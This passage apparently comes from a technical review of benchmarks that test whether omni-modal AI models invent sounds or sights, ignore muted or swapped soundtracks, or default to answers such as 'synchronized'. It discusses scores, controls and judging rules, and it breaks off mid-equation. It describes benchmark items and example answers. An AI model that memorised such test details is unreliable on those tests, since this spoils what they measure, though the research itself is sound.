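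Poor speech recognition is an unlikely explanation. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-Omni to transcribe the clips, its word error rate was 9%, measured against a dedicated speech recognizer. Adding a written transcript raised its accuracy on the object questions only from 79.5% to 83.1%, and did not help it decide whether speech and video matched. The model evidently recognized the words but often failed to compare them with the video.

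The timing questions support the same conclusion. One asks whether an event is happening at the moment it is described. VideoLLaMA2 and Qwen3-Omni answered "yes" to all or nearly all such questions and scored 50% and 51%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85%. Yet Qwen3-Omni could identify when the speech began and ended, largely in agreement with a speech detector. When the options were past, present and future, even Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 54% of the time, and the open models did no better than guessing.

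### Scores of newer models

One of the two newest sets of results on the original *AVHBench* questions comes from Ye and colleagues, who tested the smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni in 2025 before training their own variant of it. It scored 59.7% on the sound questions, 65.9% on the sight questions and 48.8% on matching. The first two scores may be too low. The precision and F1 scores in the same table imply about 70% and 79% on a balanced set, so some answers that were neither "yes" nor "no" may have counted as errors.

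Wang, Zhang and colleagues published the other source, *AVI-Bench*, also in June 2026. It covers 14 tasks, from counting instruments to locating the source of a sound, and includes 250 *AVHBench* questions on invented sounds and 250 on invented sights. They added "not sure" as a third option, so guessing would score about 33%. They tested 28 models, the newest from the first half of 2025, then repeated the questions with only the relevant stream, audio or video. The table shows five models' accuracy.

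| Accuracy (%) | Sound questions, both streams | Sound questions, audio only | Sight questions, both streams | Sight questions, video only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8 | 79.2 | 86.4 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8 | 77.2 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 77.6 | 75.8 | 82.4 | 79.4 |
| Baichuan-Omni | 54.4 | 72.4 | 74.0 | 79.2 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 70.0 | 86.8 | 44.8 | 32.4 |

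Six people who could replay the clips as often as they liked scored 99.5% on a set of the sound questions and 97% on the sight questions, so the questions are clear enough. The May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro still got about a fifth of the sound questions wrong, though it did much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 62.8%.

A model's accuracy can vary widely between benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 78% of the sound questions in *AVHBench* correctly, but only 10% of the questions about muted instruments in another benchmark. This is partly because the answer to half of the *AVHBench* questions is "yes". The sight of someone playing a cello also suggests sound much more strongly than the sight of a car parked at the side of a road.

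### Why invented sounds are more common

Models generally make more errors about sounds than about sights. In *AVHBench*, Gemini Flash reported 69% of the absent sounds but about 14% of the absent sights. All six models in CMM were worse at rejecting absent sounds than absent sights. In Wang and colleagues' results, 19 of the 28 models scored lower on the sound questions, including the eight with the best overall averages. Ola, an open model, was among the exceptions, scoring 83% on sounds and 79% on sights.

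Models do worse on questions about sounds than on questions about sights, and much of this difference remains when nothing misleading is present. Gemini Flash scored 65% on the *AVHBench* sound questions from audio alone and 84% on the sight questions from video alone. A model that recognizes sounds poorly will get more sound questions wrong whatever is on the screen. Pictures may also mislead models more than sounds do, which *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* attributes to the larger amount of visual training data and to audio-video collections that focus on the picture.

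Comparing results with and without the other stream distinguishes the two explanations better. Adding the picture raised Video-SALMONN's false reports of sound by 23 percentage points, while adding the soundtrack raised its false reports of sights by 13. For VideoLLaMA2, the increases were 21 and 18 points. The picture had the larger effect in both models, but the difference was smaller than one might expect from the overall scores. Narration may also mislead models more than environmental noise does. When Zhang and colleagues removed the speech, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy rose from 79.5% to 84.9% on the object questions and from 74.3% to 87.1% on the combined events.

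### Questions that need only one stream

Most of these questions can be answered from the audio or the video alone, so they arguably don't test audio-visual understanding at all. Kim and colleagues' comparison supports this. LTU, a model without vision, scored 67% on the *AVHBench* sound questions, and PLLaVA, a model without audio input, scored 82% on the sight questions. Both did better than any of the six omni-modal models in the first round of tests.

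The reply is that the other stream is still there, and the model has to keep it from affecting the answer. A person asked whether a dog is barking needs only their ears, but the sight of its open mouth can still mislead them. This is a fair defense of the questions, although the scores alone don't show which errors the picture caused.

Removing the misleading stream no longer has a uniform effect. Wang and colleagues write that most models improved, but their table shows gains for only 13 of 27 models on the sound questions and 14 on the sight questions. VideoLLaMA2 and Baichuan-Omni gained 17 and 18 points on the sound questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni lost about 2, which is within the sampling error for 250 questions. A few models scored far lower without the picture. GPT-4o, which received the audio only as a caption written by a related model, fell from 65% to 27%, below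 chance, perhaps because it often chose "not sure".

The picture may still influence the stronger models. It can add false reports and prevent misses in nearly equal numbers, as with Video-SALMONN, leaving accuracy unchanged. Separate results for the "yes" and "no" items would reveal this, but *AVI-Bench* gives only overall accuracy for this comparison.

A more serious problem arises when the supposedly irrelevant stream is enough to answer the question. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Omni only the speech and asked whether the combined events were visible. They report a sharp drop in accuracy, but their table shows 80%, higher than the 74% with both streams. The model had no video, so it must have relied on the narration or on how plausible each event sounded. This is possible because the real events are ordinary cooking steps that the speaker often mentions, while the false ones combine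 parts of different steps. Asking the same questions with neither stream would show how many can be answered from the wording alone.

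## Experiments that mute, swap or shift the soundtrack

Yes-or-no questions have to name a sound or an object, and the name can suggest the answer. Researchers can avoid this by editing the soundtrack while leaving the picture and the prompt unchanged. If a model still describes a crash when the clip is muted, the description can't have come from the audio.

Wen and colleagues, who compared omni-modal models to Clever Hans, published a test called THUD in May 2026. It mutes, swaps or shifts a video's soundtrack, and each edit breaks a different link between sound and picture.

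### Accident videos with edited sound

The videos show accidents, such as people tripping and falling, and some come from "fail" compilations. They suit the test because an impact usually happens at a clear moment and makes a loud sound, so a two-second delay should be obvious.

To find that moment, the researchers first had Gemini propose the most noticeable visible event in each video, the sound it made and a time for each. GPT and Claude then located the event in the frames, without sound. The researchers kept a video if the three models placed the event within about 0.8 seconds of each other and a person confirmed that the sound occurred within half a second of Gemini's estimate. They reviewed the rest by hand and discarded videos with no clear moment of impact, or with music or speech covering the sound.

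| Edit | New soundtrack | Request to the model | Correct conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mute | Silence | Describe the audio | There is no sound |
| Swap | Sound from another video | Describe what is visible and what is audible | The sound does not belong to the picture |
| Shift | The same sound, about two seconds early or late | Decide whether sound and picture are synchronized and, if not, estimate the offset | They are not synchronized |

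Each edited clip has an unedited counterpart, and the models received the same request for both. Without these controls, a model that always reported silence would look perfect on the muted clips.

The models answered in free text, so Wen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the answers into categories. For a muted clip, the categories were synchronized, delayed, early and muted, and only muted was correct. GPT-5.4 saw the model's answer but not the clip or a list of its sounds. A high score on unedited clips therefore shows only that a model rarely reported silence or a mismatch, and its descriptions of the sounds may still have been wrong.

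The judge had to label unclear answers "synchronized", which probably makes the models look worse than they are. That label is right for unedited clips and wrong for edited ones, so a vague answer that never mentioned sound could raise a model's score on the controls and lower it on the muted clips. A second rule has the opposite effect on swapped clips, because the judge counted any doubt about whether the sound fit the picture as noticing the mismatch.

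### How far the scores fell

Wen and colleagues compared six models in this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 100% on unedited clips to 13.4% on muted ones, and from 93.6% to 18.3% when the sound came from another video. Its drop on shifted sound was much smaller, at about 8.5 points. The study's summary measure is the average of the three drops:

$$\frac{(100 - 13.4) + (93.6 - 18.3) + 8.5}{3} = \frac{86.6 + 75.3 + 8.5}{3} = 56.8$$

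The small drop in accuracy for shifted sound doesn't by itself mean that Gemini judges timing well, because a model that guessed at random would be equally accurate on both versions of a clip.

The models rarely made the opposite errors, which are false silence (reporting no sound when the clip has some) and false mismatch (claiming that an original soundtrack doesn't belong to the picture). Gemini's scores on the controls imply that it never made the first error and made the second on at most 6.4% of clips. Random guessing would not produce such a one-sided pattern, but the models could have produced it by inferring the sound from the picture or by assuming that a video comes with its normal soundtrack.

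The muted clips help somewhat in choosing between these explanations, because the invented sounds can be very specific. One wrong answer in the study's training examples attributes female vocals, an electronic rock beat, rain, thunder and breaking glass to a silent animated music video. An assumption that videos have sound would explain why a model described any sound at all, but the details most likely came from the picture.

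Gemini's 18.3% on swapped clips is weaker evidence of invented sounds. The model was asked to describe what was visible and audible, but not whether the two matched. It could have described a fall and correctly described the voices from the other video without mentioning the mismatch. The judge would probably have counted this as a failure to notice the swap, although the model had invented nothing.

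### Which request lies behind which score

Wen and colleagues also asked direct questions, such as whether the audio matches the video. The main scores for muted and swapped clips come from the neutral requests, but those for shifted clips come from a request that mentions a possible mismatch. This makes the three drops less comparable than a single average suggests.

Ming-Omni, an open model, had one of the better scores on muted clips at 54.9%, about four times Gemini's, but this doesn't fit easily with the study's separate hallucination rates. For those rates, the judge sorted answers by whether the model reported silence, described a sound, or described only the picture. If a model correctly reported silence in 54.9% of answers, it can't have described a sound in more than 45.1% of the same answers. Different requests or judging rules could explain the discrepancy, but checking this would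 require the answers. As of May 2026, the study's code repository, *wvs-code*, had the training code and a trained model but not yet the evaluation data.

Wen and colleagues left GPT-5.5 out of the comparison because the interface they tested did not accept audio together with video, but they recorded some of its answers when it received only frames. For a clip whose sound was delayed by 2.39 seconds, GPT-5.5 answered that sound and picture appeared synchronized, cited the impact as the clearest evidence, and estimated that any offset was below 0.2 seconds. Asked whether a swapped soundtrack matched the video, it answered "yes". GPT-5.5 gave a confident and detailed answer about timing without any audio, so a similar answer from a model that does receive audio is poor evidence that the model used the sound.

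### "Synchronized" as a default answer

Qwen3-Omni classified every unedited clip in the timing test as synchronized, but was right about only 1.4% of the shifted ones. Each video appears in three versions, with original, delayed and early sound, so its overall accuracy was

$$\frac{100 + 1.4 + 1.4}{3} \approx 34.3\%$$

A model that always answered "synchronized" would score 33.3%, so Qwen3-Omni's perfect score on unedited clips is not evidence that it compared the timing of sound and picture.

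A model that compares the audio and video should do better as the offset between them grows, because larger offsets should be easier to notice. Gemini 3.1 Pro did improve with larger offsets on VGGSync, a second set of clips. Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o, another open model, failed at every offset size, which is consistent with giving a default answer.

*AVTRACE* (Zhang, Mahendra and colleagues, 2026) tested synchronization with a wider range of edits. It used videos from ten public collections and left some intact. In the others, it shifted the whole soundtrack or the sound of a single event, replaced part of the audio, or spliced material together. The model had to say whether sound and picture were synchronized.

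Their test set contains 444 synchronized clips and 556 edited ones, so a model would score 44.4% by always answering "yes" and 55.6% by always answering "no". All five open models scored below 55.6%, but "yes" is the more likely default, so 44.4% is the more relevant baseline. That baseline is slightly lower for models that sometimes gave unusable answers, which counted as wrong. The last column of the table adjusts for this, assuming that unusable answers were equally common for both kinds of clip.

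| Model | Usable answers (%) | Accuracy (%) | Expected from always "yes" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 97.6 | 43.5 | 43.3 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 92.2 | 41.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (3B) | 92.1 | 41.4 | 40.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 100 | 46.9 | 44.4 |
| InteractiveOmni | 100 | 49.7 | 44.4 |

Three of the models scored within about half a point of what they would get by always answering "yes". Other mixes of right and wrong answers could produce the same totals, but a strong preference for "yes" would match how Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o behaved in THUD.

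Gemma 4 and InteractiveOmni received only the first 30 seconds of each clip. The median clip in this part of the collection lasts 50 seconds, so they may have missed some of the edits. But Gemma 4 also seems to have made little use of precise timing. On a separate development set, its accuracy was 43.8% with one frame every eight seconds and 44.2% with two frames per second. A model that compared the timing of an impact with that of its sound should have benefited from the extra frames.

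Zhang and colleagues don't report separate results for the four kinds of edit, so it is unclear whether their models detected replaced sounds more or less often than short shifts. They also avoided shifting the sound in videos with speech, so the scores are weak evidence of whether models detect speech that is out of sync with lip movements.

### Moving a sound to a different action

A model asked about synchronization may give a default answer. *Modality-Shift Contrastive Decoding for Temporally Grounded Audio-Visual Understanding* (Jeong, Kim and Ro, 2026) instead uses multiple-choice questions whose correct answer changes when the soundtrack is shifted. It tests OmniVinci, an omni-modal model that groups audio and visual tokens by time and adds explicit time codes to them.

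The clips came from DAVE, a benchmark in which each clip shows four actions and has a sound added to its soundtrack. The question is which action is visible when that sound occurs. Jeong and colleagues moved the entire soundtrack 4, 8 or 16 seconds earlier or later and kept the cases in which the added sound now coincided with a different action. They did not change the picture, question or answer options.

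| Shift (seconds) | Cases | Chose the action that was correct before the shift (%) | Chose the action that was correct after the shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 603 | 35.7 | 22.7 |
| 8 | 1,457 | 38.0 | 25.0 |
| 16 | 938 | 34.3 | 29.4 |

The options were the four actions and "none of the above", so random guessing would pick each about 20% of the time. OmniVinci chose the new correct answer only somewhat more often than that, and it chose the old answer more often than the new one at every distance. It had answered only 44.3% of the original questions correctly.

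The preference for the old answer is puzzling if the model ignored the audio, because the picture doesn't show where the extra sound used to be. One possible explanation is that the edit also moved the sounds of the actions. Suppose the extra sound was a bell that originally rang while someone chopped vegetables. After the shift, the bell still coincides with the noise of chopping, although the screen now shows something else. A model could recognize that noise, find the chopping elsewhere in the video and choose it. It would get the timing wrong, but it would still be using the soundtrack. Moving only the bell would test this explanation.

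### Inconsistencies in long videos

In a longer video, sound and picture may agree most of the time and conflict for only a few seconds. *AVID* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases with 11,200 videos averaging just under four minutes. Three-quarters of the videos together contain 39,361 edited passages. The researchers also prepared 78,722 short clips, half of them edited.

The type of edit depended on what was happening in the passage:

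- If a person was speaking on screen, the researchers changed the apparent age or sex of the voice, changed its volume as if the speaker were moving, replaced the words, or shifted the sound.
- If the speaker was off screen, they added a narration that contradicted the picture or a background sound that didn't suit it.
- If nobody was speaking, they used sounds from the wrong setting or music with the wrong mood, such as cheerful music at a funeral.

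Gemini 3.1 Pro selected the passages and the edits. People reviewed its plans and the finished videos, and removed inconsistencies that were too hard to notice. Three annotators then labeled each of 300 sampled videos as consistent or inconsistent. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.85 out of 1, so the remaining edits were usually clear to people.

The models first had to detect whether there was any inconsistency. For long videos, they also had to give the start and end times of each inconsistency. The last column of the table shows the overlap between the predicted and actual periods divided by the total time that either covers. It includes only videos in which the model correctly detected an inconsistency.

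| Model | Short clips, accuracy (%) | Long videos, accuracy (%) | Overlap in time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.7 | 84.9 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2 | 81.6 | 24.3 |
| MiMo-V2-Omni | 60.5 | 63.9 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 52.6 | 75.3 | 9.1 |
| Ola | 48.1 | 59.3 | 8.8 |
| Video-SALMONN 2 (7B) | 49.9 | 25.1 | 13.8 |

Even Gemini 3.1 Pro located the edits poorly, with an overlap score of 26%. If the edit and the predicted period each last ten seconds, that score means they share only about four seconds.

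Accuracy on the long videos can be misleading because three-quarters of them contain an edit. A model that always reported an inconsistency would score 75%, almost exactly Qwen3-Omni's result. MiMo-V2-Omni scored 11 points lower than Qwen3-Omni, yet did better on the balanced set of short clips and located the edits more accurately. Video-SALMONN 2 scored 25% because it almost never reported an inconsistency. Chen and colleagues confirmed that it could describe both the pictures and the sounds accurately, so its failure was not due to a general inability to process either stream. They also found that sampling its answers more randomly didn't change its behavior.

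Qwen3-Omni may have defaulted to reporting a mismatch here, whereas in THUD it accepted nearly all the shifted soundtracks. The instructions could have caused this, because they list eight kinds of inconsistency with examples, and the sample answer for long videos begins with "Yes".

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results also suggest that the request matters. Let $d$ be the share of edited clips in which a model reports an inconsistency, and $f$ the share of unedited clips in which it does so wrongly. On a balanced set, accuracy is $(d + 1 - f)/2$, so Gemini's 69.7% on short clips gives

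$$d - f = 2 \times 0.697 - 1 = 0.394$$

Since $f$ can't be negative, Gemini detected at least 39% of the edits, compared with 18% of the swapped soundtracks in THUD. The two tests use different edits, and Gemini may have had an advantage in *AVID* because it also selected the edits there. Still, a model that is asked directly about inconsistencies will probably report some that it would leave out of a description. Part of the large drop in THUD may therefore come from mismatches that Gemini could detect but didn't mention.

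### Silence, dubbing and other difficulties with edited clips

When a model describes a sound in a muted video, the soundtrack cannot be the source. The picture may have suggested the sound, but so could the request to describe the audio, since it implies that there is some. Pairing the silence with a blank screen would help to separate these two influences. MMA-Bench, a test with conflicting sound and picture, includes silent and blank clips for comparison.

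Complete silence is also unusual, since nearly all real recordings contain some background noise. A model may therefore have had few silent videos to learn from in training. Gemini's 13.4% shows how it handles a rare kind of input and isn't an estimate of how often it invents sounds in ordinary videos.

It is also unclear how Wen and colleagues muted the clips, because they describe replacing the audio with silence in some places and removing the audio track in others. The two sound the same to a person but can be different inputs for a model. A silent track still passes through the audio encoder and produces audio tokens, while a missing track may produce none. Without a track, the model would have only frames to go on, as GPT-5.5 did.

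Swapped soundtracks raise a different problem, because published videos often combine sound and picture from different sources. Editors add music and narration, replace poor recordings and dub voices. A model that accepts a strange soundtrack may have processed it correctly and treated it as a dub. Wen and colleagues tried to choose replacements that were plausible but inconsistent with the visible event. In one of their examples, though, the picture and sound come from two different compilations of accidents, and shouts, laughter and thuds could fit both. In *AVID*, cheerful music over a sad scene counts as an inconsistency, although a filmmaker might use it on purpose.

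Asking a model to name the sounds avoids this difficulty. If the video shows a fall but the only sound is a drill, a model that reports a thud is wrong, whether or not it treats the drill as dubbed. Ye and colleagues graded descriptions this way, while the judge in THUD checked whether the model mentioned the mismatch.

Edits can also leave traces that make a mismatch easier to detect. In *AVID*, a changed voice may sound artificial, and replaced speech comes from a speech synthesizer. Chen and colleagues criticize earlier datasets of faked videos because models can detect the fakes from flaws in the audio or the video alone, but their own edits could have the same problem. Giving a model only the soundtrack would show how many of the edits it can detect without comparing sound and picture.

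Some soundtrack shifts may be too small to show up in the model's input. The smallest shifts in *AVTRACE* are half a second, while Qwen3-Omni received one frame per second. A brief impact can fall between two frames, leaving the model with little visual information about its exact time. Some errors on short shifts therefore come from how the video was sampled, but sampling doesn't explain failures on offsets of several seconds.

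In *SyncRA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided several of these problems by keeping all the sounds of the original clip and changing only which scenes they accompany. They chose four spoken phrases in each of 100 videos, each phrase in a separate stretch of the clip, and asked which scene was visible while a given phrase was spoken. They then swapped the first stretch with the third and the second with the fourth. They did this for the audio alone, the video alone, and both together.

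Swapping only the audio or only the video changes which scene is correct. Swapping both moves the phrase and its scene together, so the original answer remains correct. This version controls for the effects of the cuts. If a model does well on it but fails when only one stream is swapped, the cuts alone are unlikely to explain the failure.

A phrase counted as solved only if the model answered correctly for the original clip and all three edited versions. MiniCPM-o 4.5 solved 35.5% of the phrases, Qwen3-Omni 13.25%, Qwen2.5-Omni 2.25% and Nemotron 0.5%. A model that guessed randomly and independently among the four options each time would solve about 0.4%. A model that always kept to the original pairing would answer half of the individual questions correctly but solve no phrases.

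MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored close to what a constant "yes" would score on the synchronization questions in *AVTRACE*, but in this test it followed the changed pairing for more than a third of the phrases. The two tests differ in difficulty, since exchanging whole scenes is a much coarser change than a half-second shift, and recognizing a phrase is a different task from timing an impact. Even so, a model that usually answers "synchronized" may have usable information about which sounds and scenes occur together.

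## Conflict questions that show which stream the answer follows

If a video shows a church bell while a dog barks on the soundtrack, researchers can ask a model both "What do you see?" and "What do you hear?" A model that uses the correct stream for each question should answer "bell" to the first and "dog" to the second. If it answers "bell" to both, it has followed the picture each time, and if it answers "dog" to both, it has followed the sound.

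### Two questions about each clip

Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025), in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, built MMA-Bench around such pairs of questions. They began with 20,371 clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips with labeled sounds, most about ten seconds long. They removed sounds that often have no visible source, such as alarms, and ambiguous ones, such as hissing. They then had Qwen2.5-Omni answer four yes-or-no questions about each remaining clip to check that the source of the sound was in view and that no other sound competed with it. The researchers reviewed the clips that passed and kept 658, in 49 categories. For each one, they made a mismatched version with a soundtrack from another category.

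The model chooses the category from a list that best describes the picture or the sound. The audio-following rate is its accuracy on the sound question for mismatched clips. The main experiment, published in November 2025, covered the first four models in the table, and a wider comparison included the last two.

| Accuracy (%) | Picture question, matched | Picture question, mismatched | Sound question, matched | Sound question, mismatched |
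|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 94.9 | 94.1 | 59.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 76.7 | 58.7 | 46.6 | 25.2 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 56.4 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 18.5 |
| PandaGPT | 28.8 | 29.8 | 13.1 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 95.3 | 60.4 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 92.9 | 83.7 | 57.4 | 14.6 |

The mismatched clips contain the same kinds of sound as the matched ones, so a model that relied only on the audio would do about equally well on both. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite fell from 59% on the matched clips to 4% on the mismatched ones when asked about the sound, while its answers about the picture hardly changed. Qwen2.5-Omni lost 18 points on the picture question and 21 on the sound question, so each stream interfered with its answers about the other. The models tested are older, and the newest, Qwen3-Omni, came out in September 2025.

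The two scores together also give some information about whether a model took the question into account. If $v$ is the share of mismatched clips on which it answers the picture question correctly, and $a$ is the share for the sound question, then the share on which it answers both correctly is at least

$$v + a - 1$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave two different answers, both correct, on at least a fifth of the clips ($0.953 + 0.250 - 1 \approx 0.20$). For Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the shares of correct answers to the two questions add up to only 98%, a total that a model could also reach by naming the same category for a clip whichever question it received.

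### Silence and black frames

Chen and colleagues also replaced the sound with silence and asked what could be heard. They write that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-Omni still chose the original sound for 59.2% and 46.6% of the clips. However, their main table gives the same figures for matched clips with the sound intact, and another table gives 54.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni with silence. If the second table is right, Qwen2.5-Omni chose the original sound more often when it was missing than when it was present. The list of categories didn't include silence, so the model had to choose some sound, and the picture was the only useful clue.

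The opposite control replaces the picture with black frames. Together, the two controls separate how much of Qwen2.5-Omni's loss on mismatched clips comes from losing the matching stream and how much comes from adding the wrong one. On the sound question, the model scored 46.6% with the matching picture, 33.7% with black frames and 25.2% with the wrong picture, so losing the matching picture lowered its score by about 13 points and adding the wrong one lowered it by about 9 more. On the picture question, it scored 76.7% with the matching sound, 71.5% with silence and 58.7% with the wrong sound, so the corresponding drops were about 5 and 13 points.

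Compared with a missing stream, the wrong sound harmed answers about the picture more than the wrong picture harmed answers about the sound. A model that favors vision would be expected to show the opposite. But the comparison may understate the harm from the wrong picture, because a black video is an unusual input that could itself confuse the model. With black frames, Qwen2.5-Omni also reported seeing the correct object in 45% of clips, evidently by inferring it from the sound.

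Written text had an even larger effect. A false caption before the question lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on matched clips to 38% for pictures and 12% for sounds.

### When the question names no stream

*Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, April 2026) tests which input models prefer when text, picture and sound all disagree. It uses still images instead of video. Each item combines an image, a recording and a sentence, each from a different category, such as animals, vehicles or musical instruments. Models must say what the item is mainly about, choosing from three answers that each match one of the inputs.

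The researchers define the modality selection rate of an input $m$ as

$$\text{MSR}(m) = \frac{\text{number of items on which the answer fits input } m}{\text{total number of items}}$$

A model with no preference would have a rate of one-third for each input.

Across 1,000 items, eight of the ten models chose the image more than half the time. Gemini 3 Flash chose it in 82% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% and the text in 7%. The other two models, Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 and Qwen3-Omni, each chose the text in 52% of cases. All ten models chose the sound in less than 21% of cases, and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 did so in 1%.

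With only two conflicting inputs, every model's answers followed images more often than text or sound, and text more often than sound. Ming-Lite-Omni and Qwen3-Omni therefore favored text over images only when all three inputs were present. If each input had a fixed influence on the answer, adding a third would not reverse the order of the other two. The sound seems to have shifted Ming-Lite-Omni's answers from the image to the text, even though they almost never followed the sound. The shift may be small, because 52% is only a slight majority.

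The preference for images is notable because the text had an advantage, as its sentences almost repeat the wording of the answers, such as "the bird is squawking" for "bird squawking". The low rates for sound are harder to interpret because some recordings may have been difficult to recognize, and asking what an example is "mainly about" may encourage a model to describe the picture.

None of these choices is a mistake, because the question doesn't name a stream. A model could choose the image on 80% of neutral questions and still answer every question about sound from the audio. It could also have no preference on neutral questions and still report the wrong stream when a question names one. The modality selection rate therefore doesn't measure hallucination. Measuring how often a model answers from the wrong stream requires questions that name a stream, as in MMA-Bench or Ma and Lin's two-by-two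 design. Ma and Lin's starting model followed the audio on 43% of conflicting items and the image on 57%.

### Declining to answer

Sometimes the inputs conflict so badly that the best response is to decline. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, March 2026) introduces a test of this called OMD-Bench. It covers 27 subjects, such as thunder, a barking dog or a ticking clock. Each appears in a video, an audio recording and a written passage, and people could identify it from any one of these at least 93% of the time.

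To answer a question, a model has to recognize the subject and know a fact about it, such as how many strings a guitar has. The options are the correct answer, three answers that would be correct for other subjects, and a refusal to answer. The researchers replaced none, some or all of the three inputs with material about other subjects, which gave eight combinations for each of 255 questions. They made one version with real recordings and one with generated media, for a total of 4,080 items.

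Human annotators identified what each input showed and judged whether the evidence supported one of the answers. They nearly always found an answer when at least one input was intact, but declined to answer in about 98% of cases when none was. The table gives results for the version with generated media. Confidence is the average probability the model assigned to the option it chose, including the refusal option.

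| Percent | Declined, two inputs replaced | Declined, all replaced | Confidence, none replaced | Confidence, all replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 1.2 | 97.6 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8 | 81.4 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 | 20.0 | 59.6 | 99.7 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 28.5 | 63.9 | 94.9 | 80.5 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 5.0 | 14.9 | 93.2 | 72.8 |
| Phi-4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 91.7 | 72.4 |

All of these models declined to answer more often as the conflict grew, so they were somewhat sensitive to it. But they declined more often than the annotators did when one input was intact, and less often when none was. VideoLLaMA2 and Phi-4 nearly always gave an answer.

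High confidence with all inputs replaced isn't necessarily a fault, because a model can be rightly confident that it should decline. This can't explain the result for Gemini 2.5, however. Even if it had been 100% confident every time it declined, its other answers would need an average confidence of about 92% to produce the overall figure:

$$\frac{96.9 - 59.6}{100 - 59.6} \approx 0.92$$

Almost all of those answers were wrong. Gemini's confidence figures aren't directly comparable with the other models' in the table, because the researchers calculated Gemini's over all possible tokens and the others' over only the five options.

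The human standard is more debatable when two inputs have been replaced. Suppose the video shows a guitar, the recording is of thunder and the passage describes a dog. Nothing in the inputs indicates that the guitar is the original subject. The annotators probably chose the guitar because, of the three, only its answer was among the options. Declining to answer in this case is a cautious response to conflicting evidence.

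Al Nazi and colleagues also tested two versions of Qwen3-Omni without answer options. When two inputs were replaced, removing the options lowered accuracy from about 66% to about 6%, so the options had helped the models work out which input to use. The high refusal rate may therefore be less of a flaw than the comparison with people suggests. The low refusal rate when no input is intact is a more serious problem, since none of the inputs then supports the model's answer.

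Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. Gemini 2.0 declined less often when one input was intact (24% of cases instead of 44%), but it also declined less often when none was (51% instead of 81%). Qwen3-Omni's measured confidence rose to 100% at every level of conflict. This may partly result from the method, because once the written reasoning contains an answer, the letter that follows is almost certain.

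Text had the most influence in OMD-Bench, unlike in *Beyond Text-Dominance* by Yan and colleagues. When only one input was intact, average accuracy was 80% for text, 69% for video and 36% for sound. The type of text may explain the difference between the two tests, since OMD-Bench uses whole narrative passages and *Beyond Text-Dominance* uses single sentences. The low accuracy for sound is harder to attribute to the quality of the inputs, because people recognized the subjects about equally well from each one.

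### False narration over a clear picture

Speech can also contradict a picture by making a false claim about it. *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, August 2026) tested this and other kinds of conflict, starting from real videos, images and recordings. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions and planned the contradictory material, and other models generated the speech, sounds and images. The inputs conflict in about 60% of the roughly 3,400 items. In the rest, the model being tested must combine information from several inputs.

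In one example, a person rides a board down a sandy slope and flips forward when its nose digs into the sand. The narrator says that the front of the board snapped off, but the video shows the board intact. When asked what physical factor caused the flip, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the narrator's explanation. The question doesn't direct the model to the video, but answering correctly requires checking the narration against it.

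Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73% overall, compared with 44% for Qwen3-Omni and 28% for Qwen2.5-Omni. People scored 89% on a sample of 250 items. All three models scored lower on conflicts between video and sound, at 65%, 37% and 12%. Gemini may have had some advantage from questions that a Gemini model wrote. Qwen3-Omni judged the answers, but its judgments agreed with those of Gemini 3 Flash 93% of the time.

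Mukherjee and colleagues classified between 86% and 95% of the errors by ten open models as cases where the model followed one input and ignored the others. The input it followed varied by task. When the background sound didn't suit the scene, 52% of errors followed the audio. When a narrator gave a false cause for a visible event, the researchers attributed 67% of errors to text or prior knowledge and only 18% to audio. But the narrator spoke the false cause aloud, so a model that repeated it must have taken it from the audio in some form. The finding that models rely on one input is therefore more secure than the figures for each input.

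The ten models averaged 5.5% on the tasks where the narration gives a false cause, but 61.6% on another set with misleading narration. In the easier set, a speaker says explicitly that some of the evidence doesn't apply, for example that a ruler on screen is only illustrative, and a still image can settle the disagreement between sound and video. In the harder set, the model has no such help and must work out the cause from the video and reject a confident explanation.

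These results suggest that models' answers don't always follow the video when it conflicts with the audio. In MMA-Bench, models often answered according to a visible bell rather than an audible dog, but in C3PO their answers could follow a spoken sentence over a visible event. One plausible reason for the C3PO result is that the model can use a narrator's explanation directly as an answer, whereas it has to infer the real cause from the frames.

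### The cost of a wrong stream and the benefit of the right one

A model may do worse on mismatched clips partly because it no longer has the correct sound or picture. In *When Audio and Video Mislead* (November 2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues separated this effect from the harm that wrong material causes. Models had to identify the emotion in a line of dialogue, and they always received the transcript of the line and up to ten earlier lines. The researchers added the true audio, the true video or both, and then replaced one or both with material from another conversation in the same collection.

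Let $F$ be the accuracy with the true audio and video, $T$ the accuracy with text alone, and $M$ the accuracy with random audio and video. The loss from replacing both streams is then

$$F - M = (F - T) + (T - M)$$

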